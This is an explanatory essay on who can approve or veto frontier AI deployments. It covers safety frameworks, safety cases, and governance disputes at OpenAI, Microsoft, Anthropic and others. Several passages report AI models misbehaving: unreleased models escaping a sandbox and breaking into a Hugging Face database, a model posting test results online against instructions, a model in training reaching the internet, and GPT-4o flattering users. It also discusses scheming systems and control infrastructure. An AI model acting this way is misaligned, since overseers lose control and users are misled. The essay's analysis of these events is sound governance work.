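# Who approves an AI deployment: company safety teams, regulators and the rules for sign-off

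## Who takes part in a deployment decision and what each can do

A deployment decision is the choice of whether to put an AI model to use, for whom, and on what terms. The model may be released to outsiders, such as paying customers, or used by the developer's own staff, which is called internal deployment. The most scrutinized decisions concern frontier AI, meaning general-purpose models that match or exceed the most capable existing ones. The developer normally makes the decision, but seldom leaves it to one person. Employees test the model, safety specialists comment on the results, and executives weigh the results against commercial plans. Directors, outside testers, and governments may examine the same material.

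These parties hold very different powers, and their titles are a poor guide to what each can do. A "safety board" may make the final decision in one company and only write memos in another. The test is whether a deployment still happens when one party says no and everyone else says yes. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) asks nearly the same question of frontier developers. It asks who can stop a deployment, and does not count the power to recommend a stop, request a delay or publish concerns.

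### Recommendation, approval, veto, override and appeal

A recommendation is advice that the decision-maker may reject, so a deployment can go ahead over an adviser's objection. An approval, or sign-off, is a decision required before a deployment may go ahead. Anyone whose approval the rules require therefore has a veto, the power to stop a deployment that others want.

Political scientists compare legislatures by their veto players, which Tsebelis (1995), in *Decision Making in Political Systems*, defined as individual or collective actors who must agree before the status quo can change. A collective actor decides by majority vote. Before a release, the status quo is an unreleased model, so a five-member committee that must approve the release is one veto player, and one dissenting member cannot block it. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite a stricter rule from rocket launches, where the launch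 team asks every station in turn and a single "no-go" holds the launch.

RAPID, a scheme for assigning roles in business decisions, makes a similar distinction between people who must agree to a proposal before it can move forward and people who can comment on it but not veto it. The consultancy Bain & Company uses the scheme, and Harvard Business Review has featured it.

An override is the power to set aside another party's recommendation or veto. The President of the United States can veto a bill, for example, but Congress can override the veto with two-thirds majorities in both houses. A veto that can be overridden doesn't fit the test well, because "everyone else" includes whoever can override it, so if everyone else says yes, the deployment happens anyway. The objector still has more power than an adviser, because a board that overrides a veto has to meet, vote and answer for the result,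 while a chief executive who rejects advice can simply carry on.

An appeal is a request that a higher party reconsider a decision. A product manager may appeal against a refusal, and a tester may appeal against an approval, but the tester's appeal doesn't stop the deployment unless the rules suspend it until the appeal is decided. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a fixed path for concerns, from a named senior person to the board and then to an independent outside body, with a time limit at each step.

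The powers described above are formal. Rosenbacke and colleagues call a stop authority that nobody has used or tested "a claim, not a fact", and their example from banking supports this. The Swiss financial regulator had broad powers over Credit Suisse and voiced concerns for years, but it never used the strongest of those powers, and the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023. A party with a formal veto also needs information, independence and enough time to use it.

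### From finished training to public release

Suppose a developer has just finished training Heron, a fictional model. It writes software well and can answer biology questions that its predecessor could not.

Evaluation staff are the first to take part, measuring what Heron can do. They decide what to look for using the developer's frontier safety framework, a company-wide policy for assessing and limiting severe risks from the company's most advanced models. METR, a research organisation that tests such models, counted twelve published frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine contained capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which a developer has promised stronger protections or a halt. OpenAI, for instance, set one at the point where a model gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat.

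*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) found that companies use these thresholds differently. Some will not release a model that crosses a threshold, while others set a series of thresholds that each call for particular safeguards. The paper also found that developers often leave out a safety margin to allow for tests that understate what a model can do. Testers try to bring out a model's full ability by giving it tools and switching off its refusals, but a later user may still find a better method, so a model that scores just under a threshold could turn out to exceed it.

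If the evaluation staff report that Heron crosses the biology threshold, the framework requires the developer to add safeguards. Their opinion on whether to release Heron does not bind the developer. If they say it should not be released at all, and everyone else disagrees, the release goes ahead. Low-ranking staff can have more power than this. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that any worker on a Toyota production line can pull a cord that stops production, and nobody may punish the worker for it. A developer could give its testers the same right.

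The product team meanwhile draws up a release package, which specifies the model to be released, who gets access, which functions are on and which safeguards apply. In Heron's package, paying customers use the model through the developer's servers and may let it run code. A filter blocks requests about dangerous pathogens, but a small group of biologists gets a version without it after identity checks. METR points out that such safeguards work only while the developer keeps possession of the weights, the numerical parameters that make up the model. If the developer published Heron's weights, anyone could run the model without the filter. Whether a model is acceptable therefore depends partly on the package.

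The developer may justify the package with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Safety cases entered formal use in Britain's nuclear industry in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. In Heron's case, these might be as follows.

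- The objective is a yearly probability below one in ten million that Heron causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths, a figure that Buhl and colleagues use in their own illustration.
- The argument has to rest on safeguards. For a weaker model the developer could argue that it lacks the ability to cause such harm, but Heron has crossed the threshold.
- The evidence includes reports from testers who tried to defeat the filter and the identity checks.
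- The scope is use through the developer's servers with the filter on, so the case says nothing about published weights.

Unlike a safety framework, a safety case concerns one system. Its authors must show that they followed the framework and explain why following it keeps the risk acceptable. The reader starts by assuming that the system is unsafe. Critics say a safety case can create false assurance because a good one is hard to write and review, and Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence on whether the method works. Ziosi and colleagues add that no safety case can rule out a danger its authors have not thought of, which is a bigger problem for AI than for a mature technology.

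In the three stages Buhl and colleagues describe, the developer writes the safety case, a reviewer checks it and a decision-maker decides. Heron's safety advisers are the reviewers. They read the test results, the package and the safety case, and they recommend release, refusal or different terms. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, leadership may approve or reject such a group's advice. By the test, then, Heron's advisers cannot stop the release. Their standing determines whether they can argue against it effectively. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave Amazon's framework 10 per cent on whether designated people can advise and challenge management. It found that several people review the results, including senior leaders who make the go/no-go decision, but found no clear mention of anyone whose job is to challenge those leaders.

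The chief executive now decides whether to release Heron. She can veto a release that everyone below her wants, and she can override her advisers if they recommend against release. Other companies in METR's collection give the final decision to someone else, such as a chief scientist at one and the board or its risk committee at another.

A board committee oversees the chief executive at Heron's developer, but its power over a release depends on the wording of the company's rules. If the committee only receives a report after the release, its members can complain and perhaps replace the chief executive later, but Heron will already be out. They hold an override if they may reverse her decision, and a veto if she needs their consent beforehand.

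Outside evaluators bring skills and a distance from the product that employees may lack, but they need access to do the job. Kodama and Chen (2026), in *Frontier AI safety regulations*, list what a European code of practice recommends for evaluation teams, including documentation, computing power, at least twenty business days with the model before release and, where appropriate, a version with few safeguards. This access does not include the power to block a release. Rosenbacke and colleagues write that at most frontier developers, an outsider can ask, warn or publish, but cannot stop a release. The same is true of an embedded evaluator, an outside assessor who works inside the developer with access to some of its staff, models and records, unless a contract adds that power. Publication can still embarrass a chief executive into waiting, but it does not prevent her from going ahead.

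The last participant is a government body. It may conduct a pre-release review, but the term again doesn't specify whether officials can block the release. Buhl and colleagues describe a light version in which the regulator receives a safety case but has no formal power to restrict the deployment. At the other extreme, under approval regulation, a company may not sell a product until a regulator has approved it. Nuclear operators, petrochemical installations and railways work under comparable rules, where a regulator must accept the safety case before it licenses the company to build or operate. If Heron's developer faced such a regime, the regulator could block the release even if everyone at the company supported it.

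### The two errors

Heron is safe enough if its true risk is within the limit set in the safety case, but nobody can observe that risk directly. Approvers may therefore release an unsafe model or hold back a safe one. Better evidence can make both errors rarer. Given the same evidence, a stricter approval rule, with more sign-offs or wider safety margins, makes the first error rarer but the second more common.

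Releasing an unsafe model and holding back a safe one harm different people. When a developer releases an unsafe model, much of the harm falls on people who had no part in the decision, such as the victims of an attack that the model made easier. Rosenbacke and colleagues expect harm to occur first in the places that use these systems, such as hospitals and factories. The developer loses customers and reputation and may face lawsuits, but these losses may not match the damage. When a developer holds back a safe model, it loses revenue, and if its rivals carry on, it may also lose years of work and its position among the leading developers. Would-be users also lose out, including patients whom a better diagnostic tool would have helped. The harm to these patients is as real as the harm to victims of an attack, but the patients are harder to identify.

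This division biases the people who decide. An executive whose pay depends on growth bears the full loss from a delay but only part of the loss from an accident. A reviewer who is blamed for accidents but never for delays has reason to err the other way. Rosenbacke and colleagues compare the result to a surgeon who keeps his death rate down by refusing sick patients. They propose judging a decision by the evidence and warnings available at the time, whatever happened afterwards. This is sound, but it leaves a second imbalance. Harm may reveal a wrong release, but an unreleased model produces no such evidence, so a wrong refusal can go unnoticed forever.

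Approvers can often allow limited use of a model instead of fully approving or rejecting its deployment. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained for long-running tasks. The company reports that staff saw failures the existing pre-deployment tests had missed, and that it paused access. It then built new tests, added monitoring and restored limited access. A limited release is a safe way to discover such gaps in testing only if the first users cannot do severe damage themselves and the developer can withdraw the model, which it cannot do after publishing the weights.

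### What any approval structure must settle

Heron's path shows that a phrase like "the board approves major releases" leaves much open, including which steps need approval. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe a release as the last of potentially hundreds of decisions, many of which narrow what later approvers can do. By the time a board sees Heron, the developer may have used it internally for months. Ziosi and colleagues report that outsiders know far less about how companies decide on internal use than on public release.

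For each step, Rosenbacke and colleagues want to know by name who must consent and who can override a refusal, because when a committee decides, it is easy for no one to be responsible. They also want each developer to publish a map of who holds which power and who can override it.

An approval also needs to state just as precisely what it covers. Approval of "Heron" could cover the model under any terms or only the package that the approvers saw. OpenAI, in the policy text that METR reproduces, treats some changes of terms as new cases for review if the earlier reports no longer apply. These changes include releasing the weights and letting customers train the model further. Approvers also have to decide how to weigh separate risks together. Ziosi and colleagues found no settled answer to whether one unacceptable risk makes the whole model unacceptable when every other risk is low.

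Sign-off rules should specify what evidence approvers act on and who has to persuade whom. When a safety case is required, the developer must persuade the approvers that the system is safe enough to deploy, so inconclusive test results block the release. If the rule instead lets a release proceed unless a reviewer proves danger, the same results allow it.

Finally, each party needs a deadline for its answer, because reviewers can nearly always find another test worth running. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest that the parties define the review before it starts, since they can finish checking a fixed list but may never finish trying to understand a model. A deadline also needs a default outcome in case an approver has not decided in time. If a government body has thirty days to respond and does not, the developer has to know whether it may release Heron or must keep waiting.

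## Which steps count as a deployment that needs approval

An approver can veto only the steps that the rules require it to review. Suppose the board committee at Heron's developer must consent to every "public release". The chief executive could still give Heron to all her engineers, to a thousand invited customers or to everyone in one country without asking, and the committee would then vote on a model already in wide use. A rule that covers every deployment, including internal use, would require her to get consent for all of these steps. Some steps would still be hard to classify, and anyone who wants to avoid a review has a reason to argue about whether they count.

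### Hard cases

Everyday use by the developer's staff is clearly covered, but testing is less clear. An evaluator who runs Heron for an afternoon is using it in some sense, but requiring approval for this would delay the tests that approvers rely on. Exempting all tests, however, would be too broad. In July 2026 OpenAI announced that a version of its model GPT-5.6 Sol without guardrails and a more capable unreleased model had escaped from an isolated environment and broken into a database at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI tools. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* reports that the models were taking a test of their hacking ability at the time, so a rule that exempted tests would not have covered them.

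A limited preview is also a deployment, since outsiders use the model. When Microsoft added an AI chatbot to its Bing search engine in early 2023, only a limited set of users had access, but the journalist Kevin Roose's conversation with it went viral because it disturbed readers. Limiting access reduces the number of people exposed, but it does little about a danger that a single user could cause.

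A test in one country is much like a wider deployment, because users there run the same risks as users anywhere else. Fortune (2023) reported that a user in India had posted the chatbot's replies on Microsoft's support forum in November 2022, months before Roose's conversation, including "you are irrelevant and doomed". Fortune could not confirm that the replies were authentic, though they resembled what Roose saw. A local test can give a developer early warning of such problems if somebody reads the complaints.

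Fully reviewing every bug fix would take up nearly all of the approvers' time. But if small updates were always exempt, a developer could turn Heron into a much stronger model through twenty minor changes. Approvers can guard against this by comparing each version with the last one they reviewed, instead of with the version just before it.

Giving an existing model a new tool can change what it can do more than an update does. If the product team connects Heron to the internet after its approval, the weights stay the same, so a rule that requires approval only for new models would not cover the change. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI used tool access to decide which work to pause. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), it paused work on its research computers in which frontier models could run code or use tools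 capable of reaching the internet. It then assessed individual jobs before letting them resume.

A developer can close a preview in a day, but it cannot undo a release of weights, even to a hundred researchers, because any of them can keep a copy. Any transfer of weights out of the developer's control, including to a business partner, should therefore need approval, however few the recipients.

These cases favour basing the rule on what a step changes rather than on a list of named events. A step would need approval if it went beyond what the approvers last agreed to, by letting new people use the model, giving it new abilities or tools, removing a safeguard, or handing over its weights. Bug fixes would not need approval, and calling a step a "preview" or a "test" would not exempt it.

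### The Deployment Safety Board disputes

Microsoft, OpenAI's main partner, used OpenAI's models in its own products, and the two companies shared a Deployment Safety Board. OpenAI (2023) described the board in a paper for a British government summit on AI safety. The board approved decisions by either company to deploy models above a certain level of capability, starting with GPT-4. It did not deal with earlier steps, such as whether to train a model. The paper did not define "deploy".

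In April 2026 Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported in The New Yorker that Microsoft had quietly tested GPT-4 on Bing users in India in 2022 without the joint board's clearance and against OpenAI's advice. They drew on more than 100 interviews and on internal documents, according to Madhyamam Online's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*. Microsoft's spokesman Frank Shaw had at first denied the claim, but the company later confirmed it. In a February 2023 statement quoted by Semafor, Microsoft had also said that it began testing a chat feature in India in late 2020 "based on earlier models". That may well be true, but it doesn't establish which model Indian users were getting two years later.

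*The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarises an account by the journalist Keach Hagey, also reports that Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without the joint board's approval. It adds the complaint that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, failed to tell OpenAI's own directors about the test. The evidence that the test bypassed the board is therefore fairly strong, and on these accounts Microsoft ran it against OpenAI's advice.

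As OpenAI described the rule, Microsoft could have argued in its defence that a small test was not a deployment, or that nobody had yet shown an early version of GPT-4 to be above the capability threshold. The second argument is available under any rule with such a threshold, because nobody knows whether the rule applies to a model until someone has measured it. A safer rule would also cover any model that has not yet been measured.

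Hagey also reports that in the winter of 2022 Altman told OpenAI's directors that the joint board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later learned that it had approved only one. The directors had heard the result from the chief executive, and a written decision sent to them by the joint board would have avoided the problem.

The dispute over GPT-4 Turbo, a cheaper successor to GPT-4 that OpenAI announced in November 2023, was about whether the joint board had to approve it. Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, testified under oath that Altman had told her the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the safety board. Dupré (2026) reports in *Under Threat of Perjury*, drawing on coverage of the trial, that Murati answered "no" when asked whether he was telling the truth. Dupré does not name the model,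 but Hagey identifies it as GPT-4 Turbo.

Murati's answer is strong evidence of what she believed, but weaker evidence of what the lawyers had told Altman. She has since co-founded an AI company, which gives her a commercial interest, but she had no obvious wish to see Altman gone. *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (Khaleej Times, 2026) reports her saying that she wanted him to stay as chief executive and had pressed the directors to justify his removal in 2023. The court played her testimony in Elon Musk's suit over OpenAI's move away from its nonprofit origins. The jury rejected the suit (Tabios, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026), but that verdict does not settle whether GPT-4 Turbo needed approval.

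### Approval before internal use

The Deployment Safety Board dealt with products for outside users. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI Behind Closed Doors* that approval at release comes too late. They expect developers to use their most advanced systems internally first, and perhaps never release some of them, because a system that automates AI research can be worth more as a private advantage than as a product. A rule that requires approval only at release would never cover the systems kept in-house.

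The argument rests on two dangers. First, a company might unknowingly give its research work to a scheming system, one that covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. Such a system could gather resources and influence its successors before any outsider saw it. Second, a company with a large private lead in AI could accumulate power without any government noticing in time.

Stix and colleagues propose two bodies inside each developer. An Internal Deployment Team would evaluate proposed internal uses and monitor them, and an Internal Deployment Overseeing Board would decide whether to allow them. Before staff use a system, the developer would test it for scheming and describe its abilities and safeguards to selected staff and government agencies. The developer would also set tiers of access according to who needs what. Other proposals add a waiting period before researchers may use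 a new model.

Stix and colleagues point to precedents for regulating a product before its sale, in the rules that restrict access to and use of dangerous pathogens, new chemicals and new pesticides inside the organisations that handle them. They also examined more than 20 enacted and proposed legal texts on AI in the United States and the European Union, and concluded that the word "deploy" in most of them could be read to cover more than public or commercial release. But a possible reading is a weak basis for a veto, because a developer can defend a narrower one. Stix and colleagues call their scheme a first prototype and acknowledge that outsiders know little about how companies use their models internally, so its practical effects are hard to predict.

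OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes something similar. It divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and a model must pass a safety review to advance from one stage to the next. The review before internal deployment matters because, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese report on the policy, employees can then let the model reach more of the internet, the company's Slack messages, its code and its internal infrastructure.

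OpenAI's earlier *Preparedness Framework* based its safeguard requirements on capability. A model that reached the "High" threshold needed sufficient safeguards before deployment, so much depended on what counted as deployment. A model that reached the higher "Critical" threshold needed them during development, whatever OpenAI planned to do with it. The three-stage account explicitly includes a review when a model moves to internal use. The scheme of Stix and colleagues is similar in that respect, but it also separates the people who evaluate a system from the people who decide. How much OpenAI's review can stop depends on who conducts it and who may overrule them.

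Stix and most of her co-authors worked at Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming. Apollo is now one of four outside assessors that OpenAI lets study its models during training and internal use. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months to check claims, including that models have not tried to subvert their developers' intentions during internal use. The team's two planned reports could supply some of the information that was missing in 2025.

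### What early gates prevent and what they cost

Events in 2026 support Stix and colleagues on timing. The models that broke into Hugging Face were versions never released to the public. In the same week, OpenAI disclosed that another unreleased model had ignored an instruction to keep its test results private, hacked its way online and posted them publicly. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told Transformer that this was like a new aircraft falling on bystanders during a test flight. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California has since sued OpenAI and that the state's attorney general alleges 80 incidents showing a "loss of control", including the Hugging Face break-in, though no court has yet ruled on that figure.

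Even requiring approval before internal deployment may be too late. On 20 September 2026, a model still in training exploited a network fault to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days. Eight days after the incident, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for its attempts at tasks. This would add a check at a stage the Deployment Safety Board had not covered. The proposal does not cover internal or external deployment, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

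Early gates add costs and slow research. OpenAI said in August 2026 that stricter security for its research computers had caused "significant costs and delays to frontier research". A significant number of jobs were still waiting for secure environments. Help Net Security reports that expanded monitoring added an estimated 20 per cent to the computing needed to run the monitored models. Safety research can suffer too. OpenAI gave safety and alignment work priority in the move to secure environments, which suggests that the restrictions had affected that work. Internal use also reveals failures that tests miss, as OpenAI found with its model for long-running tasks, so a gate that keeps staff from using a model for months may delay the discovery of its faults.

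Not all of this delay counts against early gates. OpenAI stopped work in August and September largely because earlier controls had failed, and better checks at the start might have saved some of those weeks. A stronger objection is that each gate adds a boundary to argue over and gives people a reason to describe their work as something else. If internal deployment needs a review and research does not, the product team can enrol 400 engineers in a "research trial" of Heron.

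Legislation has the same weakness. California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI safety, requires developers to review their safeguards when they decide to deploy a frontier model or "use it extensively internally", and New York's RAISE Act has nearly identical wording. Neither provision requires anyone else's approval, and a developer can postpone even its own review by claiming that its internal use is not yet extensive. A specific threshold would be harder to evade. For example, the rule could apply once 50 employees have access or the model can change the company's code without a person checking the change, whichever comes first.

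None of the disputes above proves that someone deliberately relabelled a step. If Murati is right, the GPT-4 Turbo dispute comes closest, because Altman claimed an exemption that the lawyers had not given. Deliberate relabelling would be hard to detect, since a step that escapes review leaves no record of approval or refusal.

### Who should decide whether a step is covered

The approver is the best candidate to decide whether a step needs approval, because it has the expertise and no product to ship, though its bias towards caution may lead it to decide that every step does. The people who propose a step know the most about it, but they also want it to go ahead, as a chief executive often does. Lawyers can interpret the wording of a rule, but whether an update makes a model more dangerous is partly a technical question.

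Arbitrators commonly rule on whether a dispute falls within their own authority, and a court can correct them afterwards. Similarly, a developer could let the approver decide which steps need approval and let the board of directors hear appeals, with the step on hold until the appeal is decided. The approver should publish exemptions for routine changes in advance, so engineers don't have to ask about every bug fix. Anyone who relies on an exemption would record which one and why, and the approver could check a sample of these records. If someone says that the lawyers have cleared a model, the approver should have the clearance in writing from the lawyers themselves.

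When two companies share an approver, either should be able to refer a step to it. Under that rule, OpenAI's objection would have been enough to bring the India test before the Deployment Safety Board. But the rule would not have physically stopped Microsoft from running the test. OpenAI wrote in 2023 that it shared the weights of its most powerful models with Microsoft, and a partner that holds the weights can run a model without anyone's permission.

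A company can build its approval rule into the software that runs its models. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, a Russian report from November 2026, describes how OpenAI does this for research. Every job has an identifier, and the software that runs the model must get permission from a central service, Control Room, before the model produces an answer. A job in which the model acts as an agent, carrying out tasks with some independence, must have an approved safety justification. If the service fails, frontier research models stop answering until it recovers. Staff could still misdescribe a job to get it approved. They could also run a model outside the system, but OpenAI says it checks for this continually.

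## Who can say no inside an AI company

Software like Control Room can block a job that nobody has approved, but people still decide what to approve. The leading developers' published frameworks usually leave release decisions to senior executives. Safety staff advise them, and at some companies the directors can reverse their decisions. None of the five developers compared here clearly gives safety staff below executive level a veto that a determined chief executive couldn't override.

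### OpenAI's procedure since 2023

OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. Under it, a Safety Advisory Group reviewed test reports and sent them to the company's leadership and board at the same time. Leadership made the decision, and the board could reverse it. The framework also limited leadership's choices, because OpenAI promised to release only models that scored "medium" or lower for risk once safeguards were in place.

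Version 2 of the Preparedness Framework, published in April 2025, left the order of authority almost unchanged but changed the test for release. OpenAI dropped the "low" and "medium" levels. It may now release a model that reaches the "High" threshold if the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, defined as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The company also stopped re-running its capability tests on models with safeguards in place, a method it now calls flawed, and assesses each safeguard instead. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presented the new requirements as stronger. They also leave more to the judgement of the people who approve a release, which makes the choice of those people more important.

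If OpenAI had built Heron, its staff would first run automated tests and send the results to the Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from different parts of the company. The group could decide whether Heron had crossed the biology threshold or ask for deeper research, such as laboratory studies. If Heron had crossed it, staff would write a second report listing the ways Heron could cause severe harm, the safeguards against each, the evidence that they work, and the remaining risk. The group could then recommend release, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards inadequate and suggest other terms. The chief executive, or someone they designate, would make the final decision and accept any remaining risk.

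Under Version 2, the Safety Advisory Group cannot stop a release that the chief executive wants. Leadership can decide without the group's participation, so the group cannot "filibuster" by never finishing its advice. Leadership also appoints the members for one-year terms, decides whether to reappoint them, and picks the chair, who makes any final decisions the group needs.

The group has some smaller powers. It approves the descriptions of how a model could cause severe harm, and it decides whether the framework covers a model when that is unclear, though leadership may still reject the resulting review's conclusions.

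Leadership can also change the framework. Proposed amendments go to the advisory group for a recommendation and then follow the ordinary decision procedure. A separate clause allows OpenAI to lower its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable protection. To use it, OpenAI would have to rigorously confirm the rival's release, conclude that lower safeguards would not meaningfully raise the overall risk, announce the change, and stay more protective than the rival. OpenAI itself judges whether it has met these conditions.

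The board is the only body inside OpenAI with a formal override. Under version 2, it may reverse a decision or order a different course of action, so it could presumably also force a release the chief executive had refused. Its Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports. OpenAI set up this committee in 2024 to make recommendations. In September of that year, OpenAI announced in *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) that it would become an independent oversight committee of the board, chaired by Zico Kolter, a machine-learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University. Altman left the committee around that time.

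It is less clear how much the committee can do on its own. Management briefs it on the safety evaluations for major releases, and The Decoder reports that it can delay a release together with the full board until its concerns are addressed. Kolter told Fortune (2025) that the committee could "request delays" until OpenAI had taken particular precautions, though requesting a delay is different from having the power to impose one. He also said that OpenAI's agreements with state attorneys general largely confirmed the authority the committee already had. The whole board can therefore hold back a release if it objects in time, but public accounts do not show whether the committee's four members could do so alone.

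Version 2 does not require the chief executive to wait for the board's consent, so directors must learn of a planned release early enough to intervene. Kolter declined to say whether the committee had ever halted a release or demanded changes to one, because its proceedings are confidential. That confidentiality may be reasonable for a board committee, but it means outsiders cannot tell whether the directors' override has ever affected a release.

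In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company thought the document, which dated largely from 2023, no longer fitted the systems it was building. OpenAI had also concluded that its upcoming model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" threshold for hacking ability. Version 2 of the framework required OpenAI to halt further development of such a model until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard.

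On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra was the first model to reach the Critical threshold, and it still cited the existing framework. OpenAI then gave Astra a restricted release, so someone must have decided that its safeguards were adequate for a Critical model. Under version 2 of the framework, that person would be the chief executive or a delegate.

OpenAI's *Safety* page lists no rewritten framework among its posts from 7 October to 9 November 2026. The company's November account of its three-stage review only partly explains who has authority. OpenAI writes that safety determinations "may be reviewed" with the advisory group and that the board committee oversees them. Version 2 had the group review every deployment within its scope, so "may" could signal a weaker role, or the company may have written less precisely for a general audience. Version 2 remains the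 fullest public statement of who decides.

### Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, came closer to giving a safety officer a veto. Version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from May 2025, required the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer to decide together whether a model's safeguards were sufficient and whether to deploy it. The officer's duties included approving deployment decisions. If the chief executive approved a release and the officer did not, it should not have gone ahead. However, the officer was an insider, Jared Kaplan, a company co-founder who took the post in 2024.

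For models that needed stronger safeguards, the two had to share their decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before going ahead. The trust's members have no financial stake in the company, and Anthropic designed it to choose a growing share of the directors, eventually a majority. The policy did not require the board or the trust to approve individual releases. The board did have to approve changes to the policy itself, after consulting the trust, which makes it harder for executives to loosen a rule just before it would constrain them. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, so version 2.2 describes the arrangement in 2025, which may have changed since.

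On paper, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 gave a committee a veto over some model releases. Once a model reached one of the framework's critical capability levels, Google could make it generally available only after an "appropriate corporate governance body" had found the safety case adequate. Candidates included the AGI Safety Council, led by DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg. The framework did not specify which council would act in a given case, or whether the chief executive of DeepMind or of Google could overrule it.

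Meta's Frontier AI Framework, from February 2025, had research teams, product teams and other reviewers examine the remaining risk. A leadership team then approved the model, asked for more testing or required further safeguards. Under the framework, Meta was not supposed to release a model in the "high" risk category, but the same leadership team would decide whether a model belonged there. xAI's Risk Management Framework, from August 2025, assigned "risk owners" to dangers such as weapons of mass destruction and loss of control, but did not name a person or body that had to approve a release.

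| Document | Who recommends | Who decides | Who can reverse the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, December 2023 | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or delegate | Board |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or delegate | Board, whose safety committee can review decisions |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Staff who assess capabilities and safeguards | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer together | Nobody named, though the board and trust hear of some decisions beforehand |
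| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Staff who prepare the safety case | A corporate governance body | Nobody named |
| Meta, February 2025 | Research teams, product teams and other reviewers | A leadership team | Nobody named |
| xAI, August 2025 | Risk owners manage particular dangers | Nobody named | Nobody named |

A board normally has authority over the company's executives whether or not a safety framework mentions it, so a decision may not be final even where the last column is empty. But a director who wants to stop a release planned for next week is better placed with a written power to do so and a right to see the test results first.

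### The two GPT-4o releases

In May 2024 OpenAI released GPT-4o one day before Google's annual developer conference. Two months later, The Washington Post reported that the company had compressed the tests for catastrophic risk into about a week. Employees complained that managers had planned the launch party before anyone knew whether the model was safe to launch. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful. A member of its preparedness team, which ran the tests, told the newspaper that the tests had been sufficient but the schedule had been too tight.

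The Wall Street Journal later reported that a fuller analysis, done after the release, had found GPT-4o more persuasive than OpenAI's internal standards allowed. OpenAI's assessment, published in August 2024, rated the model's persuasion risk as medium, which was within the limit for release. The public evidence does not establish that OpenAI released a model its framework prohibited. There is much stronger evidence for the critics' account of the schedule, because a member of the testing team agreed with it.

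Under the 2023 framework, the decision belonged to the chief executive or a delegate. It is not publicly known whether the Safety Advisory Group recommended release or whether the directors looked at the results before the launch. Even if the testers had held a veto, a week of testing gave them little chance to find grounds for using it.

OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework the following year and said it would handle the risk through its rules for usage and model behaviour. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* noted reports that the company had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. Johannes Heidecke, who then led its safety work, replied that automated testing had helped it strike "a good balance". Automation can save time, but it doesn't give reviewers longer to think about a worrying result.

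On 25 April 2025, ten days after publishing version 2, OpenAI finished rolling out an update that made GPT-4o sycophantic. The model flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later and published an unusually frank explanation. The update had done well in OpenAI's standard tests, and the small share of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers had found its behaviour slightly off. None of OpenAI's pre-release tests measured sycophancy.

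The company trusted favourable numbers over a few testers' doubts, and later called this the wrong decision. Its explanation used "we" throughout, so it doesn't show which executive or team made the decision, or whether anyone took the doubts to the Safety Advisory Group. The group may well have had no part in it, because version 2 tracked biological and chemical dangers, hacking and AI self-improvement, not sycophancy.

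Afterwards OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems, such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality, as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence for them was qualitative and the trial data looked good. Previously, a tester's sense that the model felt wrong had to be weighed against data showing that users were satisfied. The promise did not give testers a veto, because somebody else still decides whether their concern is serious enough.

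### The 2026 reorganisation at OpenAI

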